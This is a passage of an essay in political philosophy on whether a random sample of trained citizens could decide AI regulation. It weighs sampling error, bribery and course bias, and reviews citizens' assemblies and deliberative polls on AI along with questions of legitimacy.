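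One reply is that an equal vote is worth very little. Jakobi (2019), in *The Egalitarian Quality of Lottocracy*, calculates that each of Germany's 61.5 million eligible voters has about 0.0012 percent of the say over one of 709 members of parliament. She thinks an equal chance of real influence is at least as egalitarian as a guaranteed vote with almost none. Her argument is about choosing legislators by lot, but it also applies to choosing voters that way. Saunders (2010), in *Democracy, Political Equality, and Majority Rule*, similarly argues that a procedure can be democratic and egalitarian if everyone has an equal chance to influence the outcome.

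The arithmetic partly supports them. If a lottery picks n voters from N citizens, each citizen has a chance of n/N of being picked, and each voter has 1/n of the power. A citizen's expected share of the power is therefore

(n / N) × (1 / n) = 1 / N

In a country of N citizens, the lottery gives each citizen an expected 1/N share of the vote, the same as under universal suffrage, whatever the size of the sample. But letting one randomly chosen person decide everything would also give every citizen an expected share of 1/N, and few people would call that a democracy. Democrats must therefore want something besides equal expected shares, namely that people have some power over the decisions that bind them. Under the lottery, most citizens would have no power over the AI law.

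López-Guerra accepts that his scheme gives people less political liberty. He thinks better decisions and cheaper elections could justify the loss, because the state could spend the savings on reducing poverty, and people would keep their freedom to speak, protest and organise. Flanders replies that it is hard to lose a good thing one already has, and that most of these activities take talent or influence that many people lack. He also doubts that anyone can weigh better decisions against a loss of democracy, since how good a decision is may depend partly on how many people took part in it.

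On Estlund's terms, the lottery does better than an exam because nobody rules permanently and no one's power depends on a claim to be wiser. But Estlund also wants a procedure that everyone qualified can accept as better than tossing a coin. Whether the lottery meets that condition depends on how the sample and the course affect the decision.

### How often the sample gets the majority wrong

López-Guerra claims that the draw would not by itself change election results. He compares a random sample to a spoonful of well-stirred soup, which has the same proportion of each vegetable as the bowl. If a group makes up 0.5 percent of a population of 100 million, a sample of 1,000 will include five of its members on average, and between one and eleven 99 percent of the time.

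That is accurate enough to include small groups, but not to settle close votes. Suppose 52 percent of the public supports the licensing law and a lottery picks 500 voters. On average, 260 of them will support it. The standard deviation of this number is

√(500 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 11

so a sample with ten fewer supporters, which would tie the vote, is less than one standard deviation from the average. The law's supporters would be in the minority about 17 percent of the time and tied about 2 percent of the time. The public's majority would therefore fail to win about one time in five, before anyone had taught the voters anything.

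The table gives the chance that the sample reverses the public's majority, if a coin toss decides ties.

| Voters in the sample | Public majority of 51% | Public majority of 52% | Public majority of 55% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33% | 19% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | 8% | 0.2% | almost 0% |

Smaller groups are much less reliable. Somin gives an example in *Can "sortition" sort out the problem of political ignorance?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. If Republicans and Democrats are equally numerous and a lottery picks twenty people, one party will get at least 60 percent of the places more than half the time.

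A government could deal with this by drawing 5,000 people, at ten times the cost. A larger sample would not help, however, if some kinds of people refused to serve more often than others. Suppose that 48 percent of the public opposes the law and that opponents are a fifth more likely than supporters to accept the invitation. Opponents will then make up

(48 × 1.2) / (48 × 1.2 + 52) ≈ 52.6 percent

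of the sample on average, and drawing more people only makes their victory more certain. Compulsory service would avoid this, as it does for juries, but many people would resent a compulsory week of lectures on AI.

The organisers should also ask the sample to vote before the course begins. If 54 percent of the 500 opposed the law at the end while polls showed most of the public in favour, nobody could tell whether chance or the teaching was responsible. An early vote would separate the two, but it could not show whether the teaching had informed the voters or misled them.

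### A small electorate as a target

Saunders (2011), in *Combining Lotteries and Voting*, points out that if everyone knows in advance who will decide an election, other people can bribe or threaten those voters. López-Guerra raises the same problem, because a briber will pay more for each vote when there are fewer votes.

Bribes could be very large for an AI law. If 260 of the 500 voters supported it, a company would have to change eleven votes to defeat it. If defeating the law were worth a billion dollars, the company could pay up to about 90 million dollars for each vote. With 100 million voters and the same 52 percent majority, it would have to change just over two million votes and could pay at most 500 dollars for each. Secluding the voters makes bribery harder, and so do secret ballots, because the briber can't check how anyone voted. Neither would stop a company from offering well-paid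 jobs afterwards to people who had argued its case in the discussions.

Saunders prefers to let everyone vote and then draw a single ballot to decide the outcome. Nobody would know whom to bribe, and each voter might find it easier to think of the common good. But a law with 52 percent support would then fail 48 percent of the time, more than twice as often as with a random sample of 500 voters. A view held by only 2 percent of citizens would prevail in one vote out of fifty. People may tolerate this for ordinary policies, but it is alarming if one possible outcome is irreversible. Saunders himself prefers his method less strongly when the alternative is a larger sample.

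### Can a short course teach enough?

Brennan, who wants an exam for voters, is sympathetic to the lottery but doubts that the course would work. He thinks it is easier to find competent people than to create them. López-Guerra quotes him as saying that most undergraduates still don't understand basic microeconomics after a semester, so a couple of days of deliberation can't teach people the social science they need to judge policies.

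López-Guerra replies by distinguishing three things a voter might know about a policy: what it will probably do, why it will do that, and how to do the research that would find out. He thinks Brennan asks for the explanation when the prediction would be enough, because on Brennan's own view all that matters is whether voters choose the better policy. A parent who isn't a neurologist can still make a competent decision about surgery for a child's brain tumour by asking several neurologists and following their combined advice. López-Guerra calls the belief that one must be an expert to make proper use of experts the "expertise fallacy".

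He adds that competence depends on the task. A mathematician from MIT is no more competent at adding single digits than anyone else with basic training. Voters usually only have to judge which of a few options is better, not by how much, so knowledge beyond a certain point helps them little.

In his model lesson, fifty randomly chosen economics professors would score the candidates' economic proposals, and voters would read the scores. His example is a panel of economists who assessed the 2017 Republican tax reform. Weighted by each economist's confidence, only 2 percent agreed that it would promote growth, and nobody strongly agreed. Voters can learn this in seconds, and he thinks it is far more useful to them than microeconomics. He doesn't report how many of the others disagreed and how many were unsure, which careful voters would want to know, but they would still learn that hardly any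 of these economists believed the main claim for the reform.

In his post on the lottery, Somin also doubts that a week or two is enough to teach people about more than a small part of what a modern government does. This matters less for a referendum on one law, but he thinks groups with a narrow subject may neglect trade-offs with other policies. For example, 500 people who had spent a week on the dangers of AI might forget that the inspectors' salaries could have paid for nurses. Longer service would teach people more, but over several years it would turn them into a professional governing class.

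His other objection is that whoever designs the course can skew it. Somebody has to choose the issues and speakers, and he expects a ruling party to choose in its own favour. Under universal suffrage, voters at least get their misinformation from different sources, so no single bias affects them all.

López-Guerra admits that politicians could skew the course and that universal suffrage has an advantage in countries that can't prevent this. He thinks other countries could largely protect the course, and that an exam is just as easy to skew. This is a fair answer to Brennan, since a biased syllabus can distort either one, but it is less convincing as an answer to people who would rather keep universal suffrage.

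A slightly skewed course could reverse the result. If 260 of the 500 voters start out in favour of the law and 240 against, wrongly persuading 20 supporters, or one voter in 25, to oppose it would be enough. A larger sample reduces the effect of chance but not of a bad course, because everyone attends the same lectures.

López-Guerra also argues that the lottery would preserve any "wisdom of crowds" in large electorates, but the point about shared lectures applies here too. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if each voter is more likely than not to be right and voters err independently, the majority of a large electorate is almost always right. With 501 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time, the majority is right about 99 percent of the time. If a misleading course lowers each voter's chance to 45 percent, the majority's chance falls to about 1 percent.

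### When the experts disagree

López-Guerra's model lesson works because the economists gave voters a fairly clear message. Suppose the organisers ask fifty AI researchers, drawn at random from those who answered AI Impacts' latest survey, how likely AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. About twelve would say 1 percent or less, about thirteen would say 25 percent or more, and the rest would be in between. The voters could learn this in seconds too, but they couldn't learn from it whether the law is a good idea, which is what the panel was supposed to tell them.

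Following the experts' combined advice doesn't help much either. About half the surveyed researchers put the risk at 10 percent or more, so whether most of a panel of fifty did would depend on who was drawn. In 95 percent of draws, between about 37 and 65 percent of the panel would put the risk that high.

A parent who heard such different opinions from neurologists would ask them for their reasons. The voters would have to do the same, and would then need the second kind of knowledge, the explanations that López-Guerra says they can do without. People can still use experts without being experts themselves, but only if the experts roughly agree. Brennan's doubt about short courses is therefore stronger for AI than for tax policy. FRI's worried experts and sceptics still disagreed widely after perhaps 50 to 100 hours, and a week-long course would give the voters about 40. The voters might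 be easier to persuade than people who started out strongly opposed, but that would not mean they judged well.

A better vote is also harder to define for AI risks. López-Guerra argues that informed voters choose better by standards that nobody can reasonably deny, mainly citing the choice of an honest candidate over a corrupt one with the same politics. Nobody denies that avoiding extinction is better than causing it, but this doesn't settle whether a licensing law is worth its drawbacks.

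The course could still help by teaching voters what the law says, who would issue licences, and what happened when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. It could also teach them that the experts are divided, which many people who have heard only one side don't know. The organisers could show them what the law would be worth at different levels of risk. Some voters might find that they would support it whether the risk was 1 percent or 25 percent, so they wouldn't have to decide which experts to believe. For the others, the choice of instructors could decide their vote.

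Choosing the instructors brings back the ranking that the lottery was meant to avoid. According to Jakobi, the philosopher Alexander Guerrero's plan for a randomly chosen legislature would use one procedure to determine who counts as an expert and another to decide which experts may speak. The first procedure is a competence criterion, open to the same objections as a degree or a publication record. The instructors would have no vote, but everybody who can vote would have to listen to them, which would give them far more influence than a witness at a public hearing.

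### Who should teach the voters

The organisers could also draw the instructors by lot, as López-Guerra suggests for his economists. Then nobody could accuse them of picking their friends, but they would still have to decide who is eligible. Suppose the pool is 1,000 published machine learning researchers, 400 of them worried about catastrophe. If the organisers add 200 safety researchers who write mostly reports and essays, all of them worried, the worried share rises from 40 to 50 percent. It would be easy to argue for or against either pool.

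Chance is a problem too if the instructors teach in person, because there can't be many of them. If a quarter of the pool puts the risk at 1 percent or less and another quarter at 25 percent or more, the probability that eight instructors include nobody from at least one of these groups is

2 × 0.75⁸ − 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.20

About one course in five would therefore leave out one end of the debate. A panel of fifty would almost never do so, but its members could give the voters little more than written scores.

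Opposing sides could name the instructors instead. López-Guerra hints at this when he compares the course to a trial in which the candidates debate and call experts. In a referendum, the campaigns for and against the law could each name half of the instructors. Neither campaign could complain that the organisers had silenced it, and each would have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. This seems the easiest remedy to justify to citizens who distrust each other.

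But equal halves can give a false impression of what experts think. The surveyed researchers divided almost evenly on whether the risk is at least 10 percent, so equal halves would not mislead anyone much about that. But 72 percent of them thought society should do more research on AI safety, and equal halves would make opinion on that question look evenly split. Two campaigns would also leave out people who want a different law altogether. Each campaign would choose its most persuasive speakers, who aren't necessarily the best judges of the risk, and Goldman's novice would have trouble telling persuasive speakers from good judges.

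Under a third arrangement, the 500 would choose their own instructors, so no official would have to decide who is an expert. But the voters would be choosing before the course had taught them anything, and they would probably go by fame, confidence or agreement with what they already believed. Nguyen's warning about poor judges picking poor advisers applies here. If they chose by majority, the 260 supporters of the law could fill every place. If each group of 50 named one instructor, the instructors' views would roughly match the voters' existing opinions, and people who already feared AI would hear from someone who agreed with them.

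These arrangements would work better together. The campaigns could name most of the instructors, a panel of fifty drawn by lot could show how opinion divides among researchers, and the voters could call a few more witnesses once they had heard enough to know what was missing. Someone would still have to define the panel's pool, but that choice would have less influence because the voters would also hear from other people. This would do a lot to prevent deliberate bias, but without a valid test of who judges the risk better, no way of choosing instructors could show the voters which experts are right.

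López-Guerra has also suggested a more cautious version, which he calls a nomination lottery. The sample would take the course and choose the candidates, and then the whole public would vote on them. Applied to AI, 500 citizens could spend their week reducing a dozen possible laws to two or three for everyone to vote on. A skewed course could still keep a good law off the ballot, but a bad law couldn't pass unless the public agreed.

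## Citizens' assemblies on AI

No country has tried the enfranchisement lottery, but universities, governments and companies often choose people at random, teach them about a subject and ask what they think. A citizens' assembly usually ends with recommendations that the members write together. In a deliberative poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin developed in the 1980s, participants answer the same questions before and after the event. During the event, they read balanced briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other (*DeliberationBench*, 2026).

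Several such events since 2025 have been about AI. Those that chose participants at random mostly dealt with everyday uses, while the people who met to discuss catastrophe were mostly self-selected.

### Forty Swiss residents

In November 2025, 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland spent two weekends discussing AI at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes how they were selected. The Federal Statistical Office supplied 7,000 random addresses, 734 people answered a questionnaire, and 177 of them were willing and able to attend all four days. The organisers then held a lottery among these volunteers, weighted so that the group would resemble the population in age, sex, education and political views.

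The weighting corrected some of the effects of volunteering. People with a university-level education made up 44 percent of those who answered the questionnaire, 49 percent of the volunteers and 37.5 percent of the assembly. The weighting could not correct for traits that the questionnaire did not measure. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew too little about AI, whose participation would have revealed the most about whether teaching works.

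Demoscan, a Swiss association that runs such events, designed the programme. The main speaker, Marcel Salathé of the EPFL AI Center, helped to organise the assembly. He explained the history of AI, how it works, what resources it needs, and what Switzerland is doing. Two members of parliament, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, discussed regulation and data security. The centre describes no sessions about catastrophe, so the members don't seem to have heard worried and unworried researchers debate each other.

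The 20 proposals include a federal AI office, a label for work made by humans, support for people who lose their jobs, and a task force against cybercrime. None is about losing control of AI, although 63 percent of those who answered the questionnaire were very or extremely concerned that AI systems could become too powerful or uncontrollable. Only the preamble comes close, with its call for limits on the decisions that AI systems make on their own. The members chose their main issues themselves and may have thought other issues more urgent or more within Switzerland's power. But people are more likely to propose rules about topics they have just heard about.

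One proposal was to provide lasting funding for AI research at institutions such as EPFL, which had organised the assembly, paid part of its costs and provided the main speaker. The questionnaire had already shown that people trusted universities more than any other body to handle AI responsibly, so the proposal isn't evidence of manipulation. Still, someone who opposed the spending could fairly complain about EPFL's role.

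In a survey at the end, 39 members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 and the final report at 10.4 on a scale up to 11. On average, they said they viewed AI more favourably than before. The centre reports neither a knowledge test nor a control group. The neutrality ratings are good evidence that the speakers treated the people in the room fairly, but people new to the subject have trouble noticing when an argument has been left out.

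The centre offers the proposals as a basis for political debate. No authority promised to carry them out.

### Stanford's deliberative polls

Stanford's polls measure changes of opinion more carefully. In October 2025, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* brought together 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado. They discussed Colorado's law on algorithms that help decide who gets a job, a home or medical treatment. The law is not about chatbots or other generative AI, and the topics did not include catastrophe.

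The organisers also questioned 273 Americans and 67 people in Colorado who took no part. Suppose that support for a rule rises from 50 to 62 percent among participants, and from 50 to 55 percent in the control group because of a scandal in the news. The effect of the event is then

(62 − 50) − (55 − 50) = 7 points

Without the control group, the organisers would have credited the event with 12. But the groups are small. On a yes-or-no question, chance alone could produce a gap of about nine points between random samples of 202 and 273 people, and about 18 points between the two Colorado groups.

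A month later, Stanford held a poll on AI agents, a subject closer to catastrophe. According to Stanford FSI, the university's institute for international studies, 503 people in the United States and India discussed how companies should develop and deploy them. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft were involved in the project, which makes it more likely that people who can change the products will read the results. But these companies also have a stake in the answers. Stanford CDDRL's *Navigating the Future of AI* describes an earlier poll on chatbots that Meta also helped with.

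### Does instruction improve judgment?

These events show that ordinary people will give up several days to learn about AI and can then write sensible proposals. *DeliberationBench* also cites studies in which participants in deliberative polls on other subjects knew measurably more afterwards. This evidence supports López-Guerra over Brennan, at least on whether a short course can teach people facts.

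It is harder to say whether participants judge better. The Swiss members came to like AI more. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarises a deliberative poll with a control group, by Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, in which people became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses. But the audience at the Harvard event on AI risk in March 2026 became more pessimistic after a talk and a two-sided conversation about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for the claim in its title. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would cause extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50 to 70 percent.

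These changes don't contradict each other, since someone could welcome AI in hospitals and also expect AI to kill everybody. But each group moved in roughly the direction one would guess from its programme. The Harvard event also had no control group.

A factual quiz would not show whether members of a citizens' assembly had learned to judge the danger of AI. Suppose one assembly is taught mainly by researchers who are worried about AI and another mainly by researchers who are not. In both, the average score on a ten-question quiz rises from four to eight. The first assembly then votes for a ban on large training runs and the second votes against it. At least one has made the wrong choice, even though their scores improved equally.

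Organisers could at least find out how much an assembly's verdict depends on its speakers. They could hold ten assemblies on the same question, give five of them one set of speakers and five another, and compare the votes. If the two groups voted differently, a government would know not to treat any single assembly's verdict as the informed opinion of the public. If they voted similarly, the verdict would be more robust, although all ten assemblies could still be wrong.

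Deliberative polls can reduce disagreement on complex policy questions. Closer agreement makes it easier to write a law, but it is weak evidence that the participants have got closer to the truth, since they all heard the same speakers.

In *Machine Advisors*, Špecián (2024) considers replacing the human experts who advise democratic assemblies with language models that members could question. Human experts are scarce, speak in jargon, and face pressure from colleagues and interest groups, whereas a model can answer any number of questions at any time and has no career at stake. He notes that a model could impose its own values on the assembly, and suggests letting several models debate each other. Such debates would help less on AI risk than on other topics, because the models might all be biased in favour of the companies that trained them. DemNext, an organisation that promotes citizens'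 assemblies, warns against having AI weigh competing views for the members, since weighing them is one of the skills deliberation is supposed to teach.

### Which questions suit an assembly

Xiyue (2026) argues in *What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* that assemblies are well suited to deciding what a society values and how much risk it will accept for those values, but badly suited to investigating technical incidents, which takes speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes secret information. Assemblies are also too slow to handle emergencies, but they could decide in advance what officials may do in one and review afterwards whether officials kept within those limits.

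This division is sensible because a computer science degree doesn't qualify someone to decide how much risk is acceptable. But how much citizens would really decide depends on which expert estimate officials use. The five experts from the first section put the risk of a training run at 0.01, 2, 5, 20 and 99 percent. Suppose an assembly sets the highest acceptable risk and officials compare it with the experts' median, 5 percent. A limit of 1 percent would then stop the run and a limit of 10 percent would allow it, so the assembly's choice matters. If officials may instead pick a single expert, the assembly's choice between those limits would make no difference, because the 0.01 percent estimate would allow the run under both and the 99 percent estimate would stop it under both.

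The members would also need to understand small probabilities to set a good limit. People asked to choose between 1 percent and 0.01 percent may feel that both are "very low", although one is a hundred times the other. A short course could plausibly teach them what the numbers mean by comparing them with familiar dangers.

### Recommendations without power

None of these groups had binding power, and even ambitious plans for assemblies often stop short of it. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) describes a hypothetical British assembly in which 100 citizens would spend 60 hours on the risks of AI persuasion, and the government would commit only to responding publicly to the main recommendations. The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy* reports that about 150 randomly selected Europeans met three times over three months and gave the European Commission 23 recommendations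 on democracy, with AI among the subjects. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work.

Ter-Minassian describes France's 2019 climate convention as a model for AI. The government recruited 150 citizens by lot, and the president promised to submit their proposals "without a filter" to a referendum or parliament, or to turn them directly into regulations. The citizens produced 149 proposals in seven sessions. Most were not adopted in their original form, and the 2021 climate law weakened several of the important ones.

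Members of the convention, where more was at stake, also came under pressure. Some felt that the experts were steering them, especially when the advice conflicted with what they wanted. Activists lobbied members near the venue, and journalists added to the pressure. A group that could stop a training run worth billions of dollars would presumably face much worse. The calm that the Swiss members praised is therefore poor evidence of how an assembly with real power would behave.

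### An assembly as a witness

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), written with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, proposes a global citizens' assembly on how fast AI development should go. The assembly would be independent of governments and AI companies. The proposal came in September 2026, after the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had said that development should slow down. Its argument relies more on citizens' credibility to all sides than on their knowledge.

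Landemore and Tang think the United States and China are in what game theorists call a stag hunt. Each would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose a joint slowdown is worth 10 to each country, racing is worth 3 whatever the other does, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If a country thinks the other will slow down with probability q, slowing down is worth 10q, so it should slow down if q is above 30 percent. Inspectors and a trusted witness could raise q. Landemore and Tang want a witness whom all parties believe, because inspectors who are hired by the companies and apply the companies' definitions of danger would not reassure a rival government.

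An assembly wouldn't need to estimate the probability of catastrophe to do this. But the argument assumes that both governments value a joint slowdown more than the lead they might gain by racing. A government that agreed with LeCun might value the slowdown at 2 and the race at 3, and assurance would then not persuade it to slow down. It is also unclear why either government would trust a verdict from citizens it had not chosen, taught by instructors it might distrust.

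### Whom people want to decide

The Swiss questionnaire asked who should have the main responsibility for governing AI and, separately, whom people trusted to develop and use it responsibly.

| | Should have the main responsibility | High or very high trust |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss government or public authorities | 31% | 42% |
| Independent bodies, such as NGOs and expert committees | 17% | not asked |
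| Universities and research institutes | not asked | 57% |
| European Union | 8% | 27% |
| International organisations | 7% | 27% |
| Technology companies | 6% | 10% |
| Don't know | 27% | not applicable |

People trusted universities more than the government, but more of them wanted the government to be in charge than any other body. This is close to the view that experts should advise and elected politicians should decide, although the question wasn't worded that way. More than a quarter had no answer. Only about a tenth of those invited replied, and the invitation letter was about a university's project, which may have attracted people who like universities. The published answers include neither a public vote nor a randomly chosen assembly, so the survey provides little evidence of how popular either would be.

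*Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites a survey in which Americans trusted independent experts more than the federal government or the industry to set limits on AI. Yet nearly 8 in 10 think it is urgent for the government to regulate AI.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 1,502 registered American voters, in which Democrats and Republicans agreed that the public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. Half of the voters thought AI was moving too fast. The poll was for a new organisation that Alex Bores founded after the AI industry had opposed his campaign for Congress. Choosing between the public and billionaires is easy, and people who choose the public might mean Congress, a referendum or 500 citizens chosen by lot. AI also came last of 13 issues that the voters said they cared about, which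 suggests that many of them want a say but don't want to spend a week in an assembly to get it.

These surveys measure what people think of institutions in general, not whether they would accept a particular decision that went against them. No published experiment seems to have tested this with citizens left out of an assembly on AI. Ter-Minassian cites an experiment by Arras and Braun showing that inclusive consultation can make regulation more legitimate, though an experiment can only show that people see it as more legitimate. An experiment by Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, found an "AI penalty", meaning that people thought worse of deliberation and were less willing to join in if AI helped to run it. This penalty could affect Stanford's online platform, which uses AI.

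A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could tell a large sample of people that a new rule forbids a certain training run, randomly vary whether they attribute the rule to parliament, a panel of scientists or an assembly of 500 citizens, and ask whether people accept it. The answers of people who disliked the rule would be the most informative, since almost everyone accepts decisions they agree with.

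### Acceptance and acceptability

Such an experiment would measure acceptance, meaning whether people go along with a decision or regard it as legitimate. Estlund requires acceptability, meaning that every qualified point of view could accept the justification for the power behind the decision. Writers on AI often conflate the two. For example, the Social Science Research Council's *A Citizens Track on AI Governance* presents a report warning that without public participation, AI governance will "lack legitimacy and risk public backlash". A pollster can try to predict a backlash, but not legitimacy in Estlund's sense.

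People may accept power that can't be justified to everyone. Even if 95 percent of a country is happy with the seven-member licensing panel discussed earlier, the panel fails Estlund's requirement if the other 5 percent have a reasonable objection. It would still fail if they all changed their minds, because a possible reasonable objection counts even when nobody makes it. The UN's 117 to 2 vote for its AI panel also measured only acceptance.

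People may also reject power that has a good justification. After a fair referendum, a false rumour that someone rigged the count could lead thousands of people to protest. A company might defy a licensing law simply because the law costs it money. Neither reaction shows that anyone had a reasonable objection to the referendum or the law.

Acceptance also changes for reasons unrelated to justification. In the survey Rose cites, Democrats and independents trusted the federal government less than Republicans did to set limits on AI, and he thinks this is probably because Republicans held power in Washington. If the Democrats won the next election, the figures might well reverse, although the government's right to regulate AI would still rest on the same constitution and equal votes.

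On Estlund's terms, an assembly chosen by lot has the same advantage as the enfranchisement lottery, although weighting the draw complicates this slightly. A Swiss volunteer with a degree had a smaller chance of a place than a similar volunteer without one, because graduates had volunteered in large numbers. If he asks "why them and not me?", the organisers can say that they wanted the group to resemble the country, which doesn't rank him below anyone. They would find it harder to answer a citizen who objected to the speakers.

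Surveys can still help assess acceptability if they ask people why they object. For example, someone might reject an assembly's ban on a training run because she had hoped to sell computers to the company planning it, which is not a reason that others must take seriously. If she objected instead that the members had heard only from worried researchers, the organisers would have to answer her, even if nobody else in the sample raised the same objection.
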